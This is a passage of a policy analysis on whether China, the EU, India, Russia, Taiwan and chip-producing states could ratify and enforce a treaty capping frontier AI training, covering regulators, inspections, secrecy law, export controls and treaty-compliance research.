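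ControlAI's regulators would need to refuse things that powerful people want. In China, the author argues, they would face pressure from the central leadership, local governments and industry. A regulator might begin by overlooking an under-reported training run, then accept a test in which a company had hidden a model's real abilities. Eventually a laboratory could be close to superintelligence while its regulator was either unaware or complicit.

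The paper's first example is electric power, and the history supports it. In 2003 China opened the State Electricity Regulatory Commission, modelled on Western utility regulators. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, still set prices and approved major power plants, so the new commission lacked the two powers it most needed. The government merged the commission into the National Energy Administration in 2013. An AI regulator could fail in the same way if the treaty required China to create an agency but did not specify its powers.

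The other example is Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma. Ant planned to raise about $34 billion in November 2020, which would have been the largest share sale in history. The securities regulator cleared the sale on 21 October. Three days later Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Four agencies summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Xi had personally made the decision.

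The Ant case shows that Chinese regulators follow the leadership, but it is weak evidence that political interference loosens regulation, because the interference made regulation stricter. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans while keeping very little of the risk on its own books, and regulators had long tolerated this. An AI regulator that obeyed Xi would enforce a treaty strictly for as long as he wanted. ControlAI's design would fail when he changed his mind, because the regulator could not resist him.

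The United States has a milder form of the same problem, now that presidents can more easily dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies. But American companies and campaigners can at least sue an agency that ignores the law, and journalists can expose it. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the Chinese state has dismantled the independent organisations that might do the same. Chinese experts can advise and citizens can complain online, but neither can force the government to act.

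### Local officials who protect industry

Provincial and city governments carry out much of what Beijing decides. Their leaders win promotion partly through growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company from inspectors. For example, according to one account, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement between 2013 and 2017, and stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

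Research on pollution data supports the general pattern. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found that about half the Chinese cities it examined reported suspicious daily figures between 2001 and 2010, with numbers clustered just under the limit for a clean day. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of one common pollutant rose by 35% as soon as automatic monitors replaced the old reporting system, and stayed higher. Both studies cover cities across China, so they do not show that Hebei and Shandong were unusual.

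The author's account of how the data improved needs correcting. Most automatic monitors were running by the end of 2014, and the first central inspection team reached Hebei only in January 2016, so better instruments had improved the data before the inspectors came. Inspectors were still necessary. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the intakes of monitors with cotton gauze, and in 2017 the environment ministry sent 5,600 inspectors to Beijing, Tianjin and 26 nearby cities, many of them in Hebei and Shandong.

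The Montreal Protocol, a closer precedent, required China to stop producing the gas CFC-11 by 2010. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace new emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. These accounted for 40% to 60% of a global rise that began around 2013. The central government had missed or tolerated the breach for years. It cracked down after foreign scientists published the evidence, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to roughly their earlier level.

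So a treaty can work in China even where local compliance fails, provided that outsiders can detect the breach and the central government wants to end it. The first condition is harder to meet for AI. Gas from an illegal factory drifts to Korea, but a training run leaves no comparable trace. A five-year breach would also be far too long, because a large data centre can break the limit in hours. A drafter should want power meters and chip monitors that send readings to Beijing and to the treaty's own staff without passing through a provincial office.

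It is reasonable to fear that local governments would protect AI, although the evidence offered is indirect and includes no documented case. Anhui province has backed the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built its economic plans partly around data centres. Both provinces would lose investment under a cap, so their officials might be slow to report a cluster.

### Companies that evade the rules

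ControlAI's plan draws on industries such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where companies run internal safety committees because they fear lawsuits and regulators. The author argues that such committees are often weak in China's fiercely competitive technology industry. The author's example is Pinduoduo, a shopping company whose app exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps.

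Independent evidence confirms the main facts. In March 2023 Google suspended Pinduoduo's app after finding malware in versions that users had downloaded outside its store, and the security company Kaspersky found code exploiting Android flaws. CNN reported that Pinduoduo set up a team of about 100 engineers in 2020 to find such flaws. Pinduoduo denied that its app was malicious. Chinese regulators regularly published lists of apps that broke privacy rules, but CNN did not find Pinduoduo on them, even though the app had hundreds of millions of users.

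The Pinduoduo case is evidence that Chinese regulators can miss a technical violation in a product used all over the country. An unreported training run would be harder for them to find, because it never reaches a user's phone. The case doesn't show that Chinese companies cheat more than others, since it involves only one company. Volkswagen, a German company with an elaborate compliance system, sold millions of cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and researchers in the United States exposed it.

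The author imagines a laboratory that trains several smaller models, each below the treaty's limit, partly on grey-market chips, and then merges them into a more capable one. A drafter can close the legal gap by counting all the operations that contributed to the finished model, including those used to train its parts separately. Catching the laboratory would still require a reliable count of its chips. This weakness applies to the United States as much as to China, and the author accepts that the scenario could happen anywhere.

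### What happens when China makes its own advanced chips

The author thinks the greatest danger is that China's leaders will change their minds. As long as China cannot make enough advanced chips, it has reason to keep an agreement that preserves its access to foreign markets and technology. Once it can make enough, it loses less by cheating or leaving. The author notes that the United States, which already leads, has a similar temptation to cheat or leave.

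China had not reached that point in late 2026. The largest Chinese training runs had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and Chinese companies remained short of computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the previous year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. But 2 × 10^25 is twenty times the limit in the MIRI draft, so China would have to give up training runs of that size on the day it signed.

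China's dependence on foreign chips also gives other countries less leverage than the argument implies. Washington already restricts China's access to the best AI chips, so it has less left to withhold. It could offer to relax the controls for chips in monitored data centres. That would give Beijing a reason to admit inspectors, but the offer would lose its value as Chinese factories improved. An agreement that relied on this offer would eventually need to give China another benefit, such as assurance that American companies had also stopped.

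The examples cited to show that states leave treaties when their interests change are North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's exit from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. None involves China, which has more often stayed in a treaty and disputed what it requires. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China declared the ruling void but remained a party to the convention. A drafter should therefore prepare for a dispute over whether a Chinese project counts as prohibited training, as well as for an announced withdrawal.

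China would withdraw by the same legal route it used to join, which would take a few weeks at most once the Party leaders had decided. It has no equivalent of the American election that could bring in a president hostile to the treaty in January 2029. Xi has faced no limit on his terms as president since 2018, and his promise might outlast several American administrations. A weakening Chinese commitment would be harder to detect, though, because the leaders could quietly tell officials to stop enforcing the treaty long before China gave notice.

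### Competence in place of independence

The author would replace ControlAI's demand for independent regulators with requirements China can meet, namely that regulators be technically competent and that others be able to verify their work. Central inspection teams would bypass local governments. An international body could supply equipment and training, which would also let its staff observe local officials without accusing them of anything. The Party committees already inside many companies could press managers to comply.

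The author admits that the last remedy is the least certain. The paper cites studies that associate Party involvement with better disclosure in food safety and more credible corporate governance, but food inspectors do not have to restrain an industry the leadership regards as strategic. In private companies, senior managers often run the Party committee themselves. Such a committee could quickly pass on an order from Beijing, but it would be a poor source of warnings about the managers who run it.

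The author uses civil nuclear power as the model for the rest. The National Nuclear Safety Administration and the China Atomic Energy Authority both sit within ministries under Party control, yet they work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1988, China agreed to accept IAEA inspections at selected civil sites, four years before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

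IAEA inspections in China are a precedent for inspections under an AI agreement, but a narrow one. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China offers the IAEA a list of civil facilities, from which the agency chooses a few to inspect. In recent years these have been a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. The list excludes military sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid China to make nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors verify only that the material at a few sites stays in civil use, whereas inspectors under an AI agreement would have to establish that no prohibited training was happening anywhere in the country.

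Chemical weapons inspections are a better comparison, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons outright and applies the same rules to every party. China declared former production facilities, opened its chemical industry to routine inspection and has since received several hundred visits. With Beijing's strong support, inspectors also oversee the destruction of chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War.

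The MIRI draft would let China alone block a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, which Beijing would probably welcome. When governments negotiated the nuclear test ban in 1996, China wanted to require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council before any on-site inspection. The negotiators settled on 30 of 51 members. If drafters removed China's veto to strengthen verification, China would probably object.

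### How fast a centralised state can stop a project

Supporters of an agreement can use the same argument for their own side. If Xi decided that a line of AI development threatened the Party, he could stop it without the votes of 60 senators or a judge's approval. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants within a week. In February 2020, the Standing Committee banned the eating of wild animals about a month after the government locked down Wuhan.

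The government has moved about as fast on AI. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese company that had moved to Singapore. Wang writes that officials barred Manus executives from leaving China during their investigation and eventually blocked the sale. In July 2026 officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

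On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls were only a proposal, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect the same day. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October. The draft would also ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson found in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had released models with reduced offensive abilities. The companies may have had other motives, since American developers were restricting similar models, but the timing suggests that a draft rule was enough to influence them.

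A halt to training would cost these companies much more than registration or a weaker hacking tool. The closest test at that scale is China's ban on Bitcoin mining. In early 2021, China had nearly half the world's mining, in warehouses full of specialised chips, and several provinces profited by selling electricity to the miners. The State Council called for a crackdown in May. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share at zero by July, but at about 22% by September. It concluded that many miners had gone underground, and that some had probably only disguised their location in July.

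Large AI training runs are harder to hide than Bitcoin mining because chips training one model must exchange data constantly and usually sit together in a large building, while mining machines can work separately in small sheds. The comparison with mining applies most directly to the MIRI draft's lowest hardware limit, since a government that could not find every mining shed would probably not find every cluster of 16 chips either.

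China's leadership can order a project restarted as quickly as it ordered it stopped, and no court or newspaper would announce the change. China could probably meet the first deadline of an agreement sooner than the United States could, but a year later other parties would have more trouble knowing whether China was still complying.

### AI regulation in 2026

China had no comprehensive AI law in November 2026, though the government promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Separate rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also runs internet censorship, requires companies to assess and register many public AI services before launch. Its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems not offered to the public in China. They therefore give the CAC no general power over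 training runs inside a laboratory, the activity a restrictive agreement would need to control.

Enforcement has mostly concerned content. The critique cites a 2025 review of Chinese AI safety that found enforcement selective, uneven and organised in campaigns. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, chiefly over rules that require labels on AI-generated material. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, writes that the CAC penalised ByteDance's apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. These cases show that the CAC will act against a large company, but they give little evidence of whether it could detect dangerous research, because anyone can see a missing label.

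Several agencies share responsibility for advanced AI. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, note that China has no central authority for AI safety and list the CAC, the industry ministry, the NDRC and the science ministry among the agencies involved. Some agencies lack technical staff, and many of the best specialists work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. The CAC and the NDRC have sent officials to laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, but Lee and Hedlin argue that the government still needs its own testing teams and enough computing power to run the tests.

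ControlAI proposes turning AI safety institutes into regulators. In China, this would mean starting almost from nothing. The Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and research bodies that began work in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself. Some members run safety tests, so the expertise exists, but none has the power to stop a company.

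New rules may narrow the gap. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that the government was preparing standards for AI systems from development to use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover models before release, they would give a future treaty regulator much of the information it needed.

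The draft export controls already contain a compute threshold. They would require a licence to export the core technology of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or models ranked among the world's ten best on various measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry says it wants to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The controls would not limit training inside China, and their compute threshold is 100 times the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. But they show treaty negotiators that Chinese ministries are willing to write numerical limits of this kind into law.

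### What secrecy rules mean for foreign inspectors

Foreign inspectors would enter a country where disclosing information can be a serious crime. The State Council (2024) revised the rules that implement the State Secrets Law, placing secrecy work under the Party's leadership and making each employee directly responsible for secrecy in their own post. A data-centre manager who showed an inspector too much could lose their career, so a manager without explicit orders to cooperate would be safer refusing. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

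China's draft export controls could create another obstacle. They would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and require a licence to export many models trained on "important data", as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. The controls would also cover source code. Chinese lawyers might therefore treat handing over training code under the MIRI draft as an export, so the law implementing a treaty should expressly exempt it.

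Beijing has changed its secrecy rules before when keeping them became too damaging. For more than a decade it would not let the American audit regulator freely inspect the accountants of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could force those companies off American exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors then spent nine weeks examining audit files in Hong Kong, and in December their agency announced that it had gained complete access for the first time. China revised its confidentiality rules for overseas listings the following year.

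AI inspections might work in a similar way, with Chinese officials reviewing sensitive material in advance and inspectors examining it under supervision at an agreed place. But audit files are much less sensitive than a military data centre, and the Chinese companies needed access to American investors. An AI agreement would have to offer China something it valued as much as that access.

No arrangement of that kind would save the MIRI draft's protection for whistleblowers who report to an international body. Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and life in the worst cases. The Standing Committee could write an exception, but the Party would then be inviting its own officials to report on it to foreigners, and the draft would require other signatories to offer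 those officials asylum. A drafter who wants a Chinese signature should expect to lose this provision and ask for more instruments and more permanent inspectors in exchange.

### Research limits and pressure on other states

A ban on research into better training methods would face no serious legal barrier in China. The constitution mentions freedom of speech and of scientific research, but courts cannot strike down a statute for violating it. The state already controls what academics publish on sensitive subjects. Wang describes how the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor who had criticised state surveillance, and suspended her account.

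It is harder for the state to know what researchers do in private. In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had produced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of national guidelines. Officials appear to have learned of it when the foreign press and He himself made it public. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The sentence probably deterred others, but it came after the children had been born. A forbidden advance in AI training could likewise spread online before anyone was punished.

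China also has the laws it needs to put pressure on states outside an agreement. The Export Control Law of 2020 lets it restrict exports of sensitive goods and technology, and in recent years it has pressured other countries by controlling exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Its reluctance would be political, since Beijing usually opposes sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved. It would be even warier of a clause permitting force against states outside the agreement. A draft that required the Security Council's approval would suit China better because China has a veto there, but the other four permanent members would also be able to block action.

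### Verdict on the five demands

| Demand | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Stop forbidden projects | Compatible | The leadership can halt civilian and military projects by order, but others would struggle to confirm that military ones had stopped. |
| Admit inspectors | Compatible with a statute | Inspectors need exemptions from secrecy and export rules; the whistleblower provisions are in conflict as drafted. |
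| Restrict research | Compatible | No court would strike down a ban, though officials may learn of violations too late. |
| Create a competent regulator | In conflict if it must be independent | China could build a capable central agency under Party control, with foreign verification in place of independence. |
| Put pressure on states outside | Compatible | Existing law covers export controls and sanctions; Beijing would probably want Security Council approval for sanctions or force. |

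## Checking a draft against the European Union, India, Russia and the chip-making economies

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every company that now trains the most capable models. But it would leave other governments free to host those companies' chips, sell chips to newcomers or start their own AI projects. Drafters can work out which of these governments they need to include by asking what each could do if every other state followed the rules.

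### Whose signature matters

A government's signature matters if its territory contains developers who could train a forbidden model, a large stock of AI chips, or factories that make the chips or the machines used to produce them. Very few countries have such developers. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, according to figures up to August 2026 that the writer Poleg took from a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. The database lists only known models, so it would miss a secret military project.

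The stock of chips is harder to assign, because a chip may be in one country, its owner in another and its user in a third. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share of use at about an eighth, counting smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

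Because AI companies can rent computing abroad, governments with no frontier developer also matter to a treaty. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing by the end of 2026. Three quarters of those centres are in Southeast Asia, in countries such as Malaysia. Inspectors with access only to American and Chinese sites would never see them, and cloud companies rarely disclose who their customers are. The United States could gain some oversight of these centres by attaching conditions to exports of American chips, but inspectors would have a firmer right of entry if Malaysia signed the treaty.

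Production is even more concentrated. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A few suppliers could therefore limit the flow of new chips for years, but they could not control existing chips, which Stanford HAI estimates are equivalent to 17.1 million H100s.

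Which countries must sign also depends on the cap, and a low cap needs many more signatures than a high one. Suppose a country has a thousandth of the world's stock, or about 17,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, those chips would reach the draft's ban at 10^24 operations in about 16 hours, but would need nearly two years to reach the 10^27 ceiling in Aguirre's example.

Export controls can concentrate chips in fewer countries. Verification then requires the cooperation of fewer governments, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They also warn that developers are getting better at training one model across many data centres, which would let several small chip holders act together as a large one.

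### How the European Union joins a treaty

The European Union (EU) has under 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. Its signature matters more than that share suggests because ASML, which makes chip-making machines, is Dutch, and because the EU's 27 fairly rich member states could host projects that a cap had driven out of the United States.

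The EU can join treaties in its own right, and Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, authorises negotiations, which the Commission normally conducts. The Council then decides whether to sign the agreement and later whether to conclude (the EU's term for ratify) it. These decisions usually need the votes of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, but on foreign and security policy they generally need all 27. In fields where the European Parliament makes law jointly with the Council, Parliament must consent before the EU concludes an agreement.

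If the EU and its members share power over a treaty's subject, the treaty is usually a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and every member state join. Each state then ratifies it under its own constitution. In October 2016 the regional parliament of Wallonia blocked Belgium's approval of the EU's trade agreement with Canada for two weeks, which delayed the signing by three days. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, but years later several national parliaments still had not approved it. The EU can move faster if its governments want it to, as it did in 2016 when it ratified the Paris climate agreement without waiting for all its members.

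An AI cap would almost certainly be mixed, because the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments kept that power because they did not want the Commission or the EU's court directing their armed forces and intelligence services. Their defence policies also differ, since France has nuclear weapons while Austria and Ireland are neutral. The EU could accept a limit on Mistral, the leading French AI company, but only France could accept one for the classified supercomputer its defence ministry uses for AI.

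The EU already has some of the rules needed to regulate AI companies. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission. That threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's limit, and exceeding it imposes duties on the developer but does not ban the model.

A ban on research would be harder to justify under EU law, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, although it permits proportionate limits. Any member state can ask the Court of Justice to rule on an agreement before the EU concludes it. In 2017 the court found that an agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data violated the Charter, and the two sides had to renegotiate it. Drafters of an AI treaty would at least learn from an early ruling which restrictions they had to change.

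### What Europe's AI convention left out

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, obliges parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they develop and use AI. It sets no limit on training, and it exempts national security, defence and most research on unreleased systems, which are the activities a restrictive agreement would most need to cover.

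The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. China, India and Russia had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified twenty months after signing, even though it planned to carry out the convention through its existing laws.

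The convention enters into force at least three months after it has received five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The EU's member states have not joined the convention separately, so the three must come from other Council of Europe members, such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

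The convention largely overlaps with the AI Act. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), this overlap gives the EU exclusive power to conclude the convention, so the EU joined alone. Some governments were uneasy about this from the start. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records 24 votes for signing and three abstentions. Portugal argued that the EU and its members share this power, particularly over matters that the AI Act excludes. France insisted that either the EU should have 27 votes in the convention's governing body or the member states should join alongside it.

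Drafters of a cap should expect the same dispute over votes. A single EU seat on the fifteen-state council in the MIRI draft's companion text would satisfy few European governments. The EU's membership of the convention without its member states also does not settle who would join a cap, because the Council of the European Union says it will assess the division of powers between them separately for each future AI agreement.

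Exempting national security probably made the convention easier to sign. A restrictive agreement cannot include the same exemption, because a military laboratory could also build superintelligence. Instead, the EU could accept the rules for companies, while each member state accepts the rules for its own armed forces and intelligence services.

### India and unequal rules

In India the cabinet decides whether to ratify a treaty, and Parliament votes only if domestic law has to change. A cap would need a statute because it would restrict private companies. Under Article 253 of the constitution, Parliament can implement a treaty even in areas that normally belong to India's state governments. Implementation can take years. India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, passed the implementing act in 2000 and brought the act into force in 2005.

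India's official statements on AI emphasise access to the technology. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for common standards, but also for wider access in developing countries, where computing power, skills and data are scarcest. That November, India's technology ministry made "Innovation over Restraint" one of the principles in its AI guidelines and saw no immediate need for a separate AI law. India also endorsed the July 2025 statement on AI by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The statement calls for governance centred on the United Nations, respect for national sovereignty and fair access to AI.

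The MIRI draft would give India three reasons to object. The United States and China would run the agreement and could amend it without India's vote. They could also keep using powerful models trained before the ban, while Indian companies could not train equivalents. India has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, and it refused to sign the nuclear test ban treaty partly for similar reasons.

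India has accepted intrusive inspection when the rules were the same for everyone. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared a stockpile of chemical weapons and had destroyed it under international supervision by 2009. This suggests that unequal terms would be more likely than inspections to keep India from signing.

A research ban could also fail in India's courts. The constitution allows reasonable limits on speech for the security of the state, but in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a law against offensive online messages because it was too vague.

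### Russia and international oversight

Russia has few advanced AI chips, and Western sanctions restrict its access to more. Its signature still matters because it could shelter a forbidden project and other states could do little to stop it. Russia can veto UN Security Council resolutions, and the MIRI draft's last resort is force, which other states could not credibly threaten against a nuclear power.

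Russia ratifies disarmament treaties by statute. The State Duma, the lower house, votes first, then the Federation Council votes, and the president signs. Parliament does not act as an independent check. On 5 October 2023 President Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia could revoke its ratification of the nuclear test ban, and within two weeks the Duma voted to do so without opposition. Under a 2020 constitutional amendment, Russia will not carry out international bodies' decisions that it considers contrary to its constitution. It could invoke that amendment against a training limit that the treaty's staff had tightened.

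Russian officials have objected to international control of AI. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia's representative opposed creating supranational bodies to oversee the technology and said that any universal rules must come from talks among equal sovereign states. That November, Putin told a conference in Moscow that banning AI was impossible and that Russia could not accept the dominance of Western systems. A month later, Russia and India were among only four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. Both preferred to keep the subject in a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, where either could block a result.

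Russia's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors could verify what it declares under an AI treaty but might miss what it hides. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stockpile of any country, and finished destroying them under international supervision in 2017. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from a family that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty might count every chip in Russia's declared data centres and still miss an undeclared military cluster.

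Russia may also delay to win concessions, as it did over the Kyoto climate treaty. For the first few years, a Chinese commitment to keep chips out of Russia would probably matter more than Russia's signature, because Russia cannot make advanced AI chips itself.

### Taiwan, which makes the chips but cannot sign

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks two manufacturing steps at TSMC: making the wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) and packaging the chips with their memory. Most of this work is done in Taiwan. But only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan's government, and China, which claims the island, opposes its joining any treaty as a state. A clause that denied chips to non-parties could therefore, if applied literally, cut off trade with Taiwan.

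Trade and fisheries agreements avoid the question of statehood. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". It also takes part as a "fishing entity" in the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific. Negotiators created that category so that Taiwan could accept the rules without becoming a party to the agreement.

Nuclear inspections are a closer model. Taiwan's government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but the IAEA recognised Beijing as China's representative in December 1971. Inspections continued under an agreement that the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States signed that month. They also continued after the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, because Congress passed a law keeping existing agreements in force. The IAEA uses the name "Taiwan, China" in its reports and describes its relations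 with the island's authorities as non-governmental.

American pressure did much to make this arrangement work. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA about a secret weapons programme, fled to the United States. Washington then forced Taiwan to close the research reactor at the centre of the programme. It could do this because Taiwan relied on the United States for nuclear fuel and protection.

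An AI agreement could use a similar three-way arrangement between the treaty's technical staff, Taiwan's authorities and the United States. Inspectors at TSMC would count the wafers, each of which can hold about 60 H100-sized chips. They would then count the packaged chips, record serial numbers and buyers, and check that the chips arrived at declared data centres. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

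Customs records could not replace inspectors. Widely used trade statistics do not list Taiwan by name. According to World Trade Atlas, a small site that republishes such figures, they include it in "Other Asia, nes", which had the largest share of integrated-circuit exports in 2024, at 23.9%. Different countries' records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Inspectors would have to track each chip from the factory to its final site.

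Beijing would probably insist on wording that did not imply Taiwan is a state, as it does at the IAEA. Taiwan would fear that Chinese inspectors could steal TSMC's methods or gather information useful in an attack. IAEA rules let a state reject particular inspectors, and Taiwan would need the same right. The negotiators would have to settle the arrangement before the treaty entered into force, because China could veto it afterwards in the MIRI draft's Executive Council.

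### The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can restrict supplies to the chip industry by refusing export licences, without waiting for a treaty. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older models. EU law sets common export rules, but the Dutch government decides on these licences, so the EU's signature would not replace a Dutch commitment. Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its control list in July 2023. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, including the kind Huawei struggles to obtain.

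Licensing is quick because ministers can usually act under existing law, but they can also reverse a decision quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international body that coordinates such controls, works by consensus and includes Russia, so allies have coordinated their chip controls outside it. An AI treaty could turn these national decisions into a lasting obligation, but all three parliaments would probably have to approve it.

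### The five demands in Europe, India and Russia

| Demand | European Union | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop forbidden projects | Compatible with a statute, but each member state must halt its own military projects | Compatible with a statute | Compatible, but others would struggle to confirm that military projects had stopped |
| Admit inspectors | Compatible with a statute | Compatible with a statute if all parties face the same rules | In conflict with Russia's stated position on international oversight |
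| Restrict research | Doubtful under the EU Charter | Doubtful if the ban is broad or vague | Compatible |
| Create a competent regulator | Compatible for companies; military projects need national regulators | Compatible with a statute | In conflict if it must be independent |
| Put pressure on states outside | Compatible, but EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments | In conflict unless the UN Security Council approves the sanctions | In conflict unless the UN Security Council approves the sanctions |

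## What studies find about democracies, autocracies and treaties

The institutional checks above indicate what Washington and Beijing could do under a draft treaty. Political scientists have tested whether a state's form of government predicts how often it joins agreements and how often it keeps them. Their best data come from rules on currency and torture, because there are far fewer cases in arms control.

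### Which governments cooperate

Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used game theory to model cooperation between pairs of governments. Leaders differ in how credibly they can commit to a future policy, how well they can withstand the consequences of a failed policy, and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. Her model predicts that two democracies, or two autocracies, will cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. She tested this prediction on COPDAB, a catalogue of friendly and hostile acts between states from 1948 to 1978, and the evidence fitted it.

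The United States and China are a mixed pair, so the result is weak evidence against an agreement between them. COPDAB covers many kinds of dealings between states, and states that seldom cooperate day to day can still conclude a major treaty. During those years the United States and the Soviet Union, the most important mixed pair, concluded the partial nuclear test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the first limits on missiles.

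Later researchers divided autocracies into types. Mattes and Rodríguez (2014), in *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, compared single-party, military and personal regimes. They argued that single-party states should be the easiest to deal with, because a party elite can hold the leader to account and makes sudden policy changes harder. Their data on events between states supported this.

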